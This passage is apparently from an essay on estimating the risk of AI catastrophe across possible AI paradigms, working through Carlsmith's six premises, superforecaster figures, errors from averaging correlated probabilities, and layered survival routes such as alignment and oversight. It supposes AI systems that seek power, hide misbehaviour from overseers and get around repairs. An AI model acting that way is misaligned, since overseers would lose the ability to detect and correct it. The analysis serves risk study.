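Ruthenis was mainly concerned with findings, whereas these researchers are mainly concerned with methods, so both sides can be largely right. A method can work equally well under a new paradigm, but a finding transfers only if the conditions that produced it do. Claude's good manners come from human writing and later training, so they are poor evidence about a system that learned from neither. The finding that true reward rises and then falls under strong selection should transfer better, because it depends on an imperfect measure and not on how the system acquired its habits.

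Researchers could check which findings transfer by repeating old experiments on early versions of a new design. For instance, they could put a small experience-trained agent in the shutdown test, or see whether rewarding it for cheating changes its other behavior. People disagree about whether there would be time for this. Byrnes guesses that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. His critics expect weaker and less efficient versions to come first, probably in combination with language models, and to take much longer to improve. If the critics are right, researchers could test most of the entries in the table before anyone had to rely on them.

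## Counting a possible paradigm change in a risk estimate

People who ask how likely an AI catastrophe is usually want one number. Nobody knows how developers will build AI in twenty years, so if the risk depends on how they build it, that number has to combine estimates for several paradigms, and the most natural way to combine them gives the wrong answer.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or hacking.

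Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, answered the same questions. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports their combined answers.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
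| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
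| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises multiply to 5.1%. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. He had never thought the figure was stable, since low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

### Which premises events have overtaken

As of December 2026, the first two premises are nearly settled. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Altman has a commercial interest in saying so, but Mythos 5 has attacked real software projects, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has worked out how staff would respond to open resistance. Companies are now competing to build general agents, whereas Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives was that collections of specialized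 tools might do the work instead.

If we set both premises to 100% and leave the others unchanged, Carlsmith's total rises to 9.9%. Keeping premise 3 at his 40% isn't quite fair to him, because that estimate allowed for the progress developers might make in up to 50 years. If the systems arrive early, developers have less time to learn how to control them.

None of Carlsmith's six premises states an assumption that language models have overturned, because he deliberately avoided relying on utility maximization. Such assumptions can still affect the probabilities people assign to the premises. Someone who gives premise 3 a probability of 95% because they imagine an AI's goals as a random draw is relying on a view of AI that predates language models, even though the premise doesn't mention it.

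Premise 3 depends heavily on system design. Carlsmith expected full alignment to be especially hard in "a paradigm akin to current machine learning", where developers select systems for their measured behavior and don't directly control the systems' objectives. Imperfect measures would cause trouble in any paradigm that selects strongly for high scores on them, but how much would depend on what else the system has learned, such as human habits.

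Premise 4 combines two claims. The claim that power is useful for most goals would survive a change of paradigm, but the claim that systems will pursue power depends on training. Thorstad disputes that the second claim follows from the first.

Premise 5 depends partly on a system's design, such as whether it can copy itself or keep learning, and partly on how people respond. Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure. The break-ins of 2026 were small warning shots, and OpenAI's response wasn't reassuring, since its models got around the repairs within days.

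Premise 6 is partly an ethical judgment, which is one reason Carlsmith didn't defer to the superforecasters' 40%. The premise also relies on the surviving half of the orthogonality thesis. If every superintelligence came to share the right values, losing power to one might not be so bad. Carlsmith doubts this would happen. He points out that an AI built to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent.

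### Why averaging first goes wrong

Someone who doesn't know which paradigm will produce the dangerous systems would be wrong to give premises 3 and 4 each a middling probability and multiply them if both depend on the same fact about the design. A system that learned only from reward, for instance, might be both harder to align and more inclined to seek power, so the two premises would tend to be true or false together.

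Here is an invented example with two equally likely paradigms:

| | Paradigm A | Paradigm B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is difficult | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Systems then seek power on a large scale | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Multiplying within each paradigm first and then averaging gives the correct figure, (0.06 + 0.72) ÷ 2 = 0.39. If the remaining premises have a combined probability of 0.2 in both paradigms, the risk estimate is 7.8% instead of 6%.

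For any number of paradigms, the formula is:

total risk = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₘCₘ

Here w₁ is the probability of the first paradigm, and the weights add up to 1. C₁ is the product of all the premises' probabilities within that paradigm, each assuming the earlier premises are true. With two premises, the error from averaging before multiplying equals the covariance of their probabilities, which measures how much they rise and fall together. In the example, both probabilities are 0.3 below average in paradigm A and 0.3 above it in paradigm B, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

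The error grows when more premises depend on the design. If two paradigms are equally likely, and three premises each have a probability of 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other, averaging each premise across the paradigms before multiplying gives 12.5%. The correct method, multiplying the premises within each paradigm and then averaging the results, gives 26%.

The correction can also lower an estimate. Suppose systems in one paradigm misbehave often and openly. Alignment is difficult (0.8), but people notice the trouble early, so it seldom leads to a permanent loss of human power (0.3). Systems in another paradigm rarely misbehave (0.2), but when they do, they hide it so well that people usually lose control (0.9). The averages are still 0.5 and 0.6, and their product is still 0.30. But multiplying within each paradigm gives 0.24 and 0.18, which average 0.21. With the remaining premises again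 at 0.2, the total falls from 6% to 4.2%.

Carlsmith's method avoids this error if people follow it exactly. In the first example, anyone who supposes that alignment is difficult should think paradigm B four times as likely as paradigm A. The probability of power-seeking is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78, and multiplying that by 0.5 gives the correct answer, 0.39. But few people would make that adjustment in their heads, and Carlsmith warned that forecasters might treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

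The superforecasters may have done so. Their direct estimate of the chance that all six premises are true was 1%, but multiplying their estimates for the separate premises gives about 0.2%. Part of the gap could come from using medians, because the product of the median estimates for each premise doesn't have to equal the median of the direct estimates.

### Setting the weights

Each paradigm's weight should be the probability that the first systems able to disempower people will come from it. Current popularity is a poor guide to this probability, because a design that a billion people use might stop improving before it becomes dangerous. Early results and funding give some evidence about candidates such as continual learning and brain-like AI, but people could still disagree widely about the weights.

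That disagreement can matter more than the averaging error. In the first example, a 10% weight on paradigm B gives a total of 2.5%, and a 90% weight gives 13.1%. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) reports a real estimate that treats different systems separately. Evan Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, but he puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% because he is worried about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself.

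Carlsmith made a point in 2023 that helps with setting weights. He noticed that many people become more worried whenever a new model impresses them, and argued that if they can predict this will happen with the next model, they should be more worried already.

Someone who considers only paradigm A puts the risk at 1.2%. If they also think there is an even chance that paradigm B will replace it, and that the risk would then be 14.4%, they can foresee that their estimate may rise but won't fall. An estimate that allows for both possibilities today is the average of the two, 7.8%.

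A risk estimate also has to match each piece of evidence to the paradigm it came from. To show that alignment is difficult, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne cited a Google DeepMind list of AI systems that had pursued the wrong goal. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, objects that half of the examples are older than the training method they were supposed to discredit, and that many didn't involve reinforcement learning. Svarc acknowledges that someone could reply that alignment has failed under many methods, so perhaps it will fail under the next one too. This would be a pessimistic meta-induction about AI safety. As with Laudan's list, the strength of the argument depends on how people chose the examples, and a list of failures leaves out the successes.

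A paradigm that nobody has described is harder to include in the estimate. Giving it the average values, 0.5 and 0.6, assumes that it lies halfway between the known paradigms and that its two premises are unrelated. It could instead be safer than paradigm A or more dangerous than paradigm B.

A range reflects our uncertainty better than a single estimate. Suppose the unknown paradigm has a weight of 20% and the other two have 40% each. The known paradigms contribute 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.312, and the unknown one adds between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the sum by 0.2 for the remaining premises gives a total between 6.2% and 10.2%. Using the average values would give 7.4%, which looks far more precise than our knowledge allows.

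Even for an unknown paradigm, Goodhart's law is a reason not to put the difficulty of alignment near 0 if developers still select systems by an imperfect measure. But we can't use it to decide whether the right value is 0.3 or 0.9.

### Layers of protection that fail together

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the calculation from the other side and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

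- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that wants to.

They compare these four layers to slices of Swiss cheese, since disaster occurs only if all four fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years, so their figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

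Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but not the even odds. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseer is aligned. If half of the chance of successful oversight depends on aligned AI, oversight has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, and the total risk becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. Some oversight might also depend on a successful ban. If a third of the chance of successful oversight depends on aligned AI, a third on a ban, and a third on neither, the risk is 10.4%.

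The exact figures mean little, because Grossi gets them by assigning equal probabilities to possibilities he has no evidence to choose between, a method he admits is controversial. The direction of the correction is more convincing, and a possible paradigm change gives another reason for it. If a system doesn't reason in words, developers will find it harder both to correct its goals in training and to catch it misbehaving later, so one design decision could weaken two layers of protection at once.

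Grossi also argues that trying to use one layer can damage another. He suggests that research on nuclear power slowed after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so safer reactors arrived later than they might have. A ban on AI research that eventually failed could likewise leave people with outdated methods of oversight, facing an AI that had mostly improved itself. Only a forecaster who had thought of this effect could allow for it when estimating how well oversight would work after a failed ban.

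Unknown ways to survive cause the same difficulty as unknown paradigms. If we add a fifth layer for "something else" and give it even odds of working, the risk halves to about 3.1%. If "something else" covers four separate possibilities, each with even odds, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that no number for this layer has a sensible basis.

### The case for keeping simple chains

In reply to Leonard Dung, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives only an upper bound on the risk. Dung also pointed out that their list may be incomplete. Cappelen and colleagues think the bound is still informative. To predict whether a friend will come to your party, you can list the obvious reasons they might not, such as illness or a canceled babysitter, and you will seldom miss the real one. But people have much less experience with changes of AI paradigm than with parties, so their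 lists are more likely to leave out something important.

Carlsmith's chain, by contrast, gives a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes one such route, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event makes it collapse.

A long list of premises can also push estimates down, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and Nate Soares called Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith replies that a single overall guess has its own bias, since it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

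The superforecasters' answers are a good argument for his side, because the chain of premises showed where they disagreed with him. Their total was a fifth of his, even though they thought alignment would be harder than he did. It was lower because they gave lower probabilities to what happens afterward, especially premise 5, which he put at 40% and they put at 5%.

Forecasters can keep this advantage by estimating the same six premises separately for each paradigm. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* has already turned Carlsmith's premises into an interactive model, and someone could add the paradigm as a variable. Most of the extra work would be on premises 3, 4 and 5, because the incentives to build powerful AI and how bad it would be to lose control to it hardly depend on how the AI learns.
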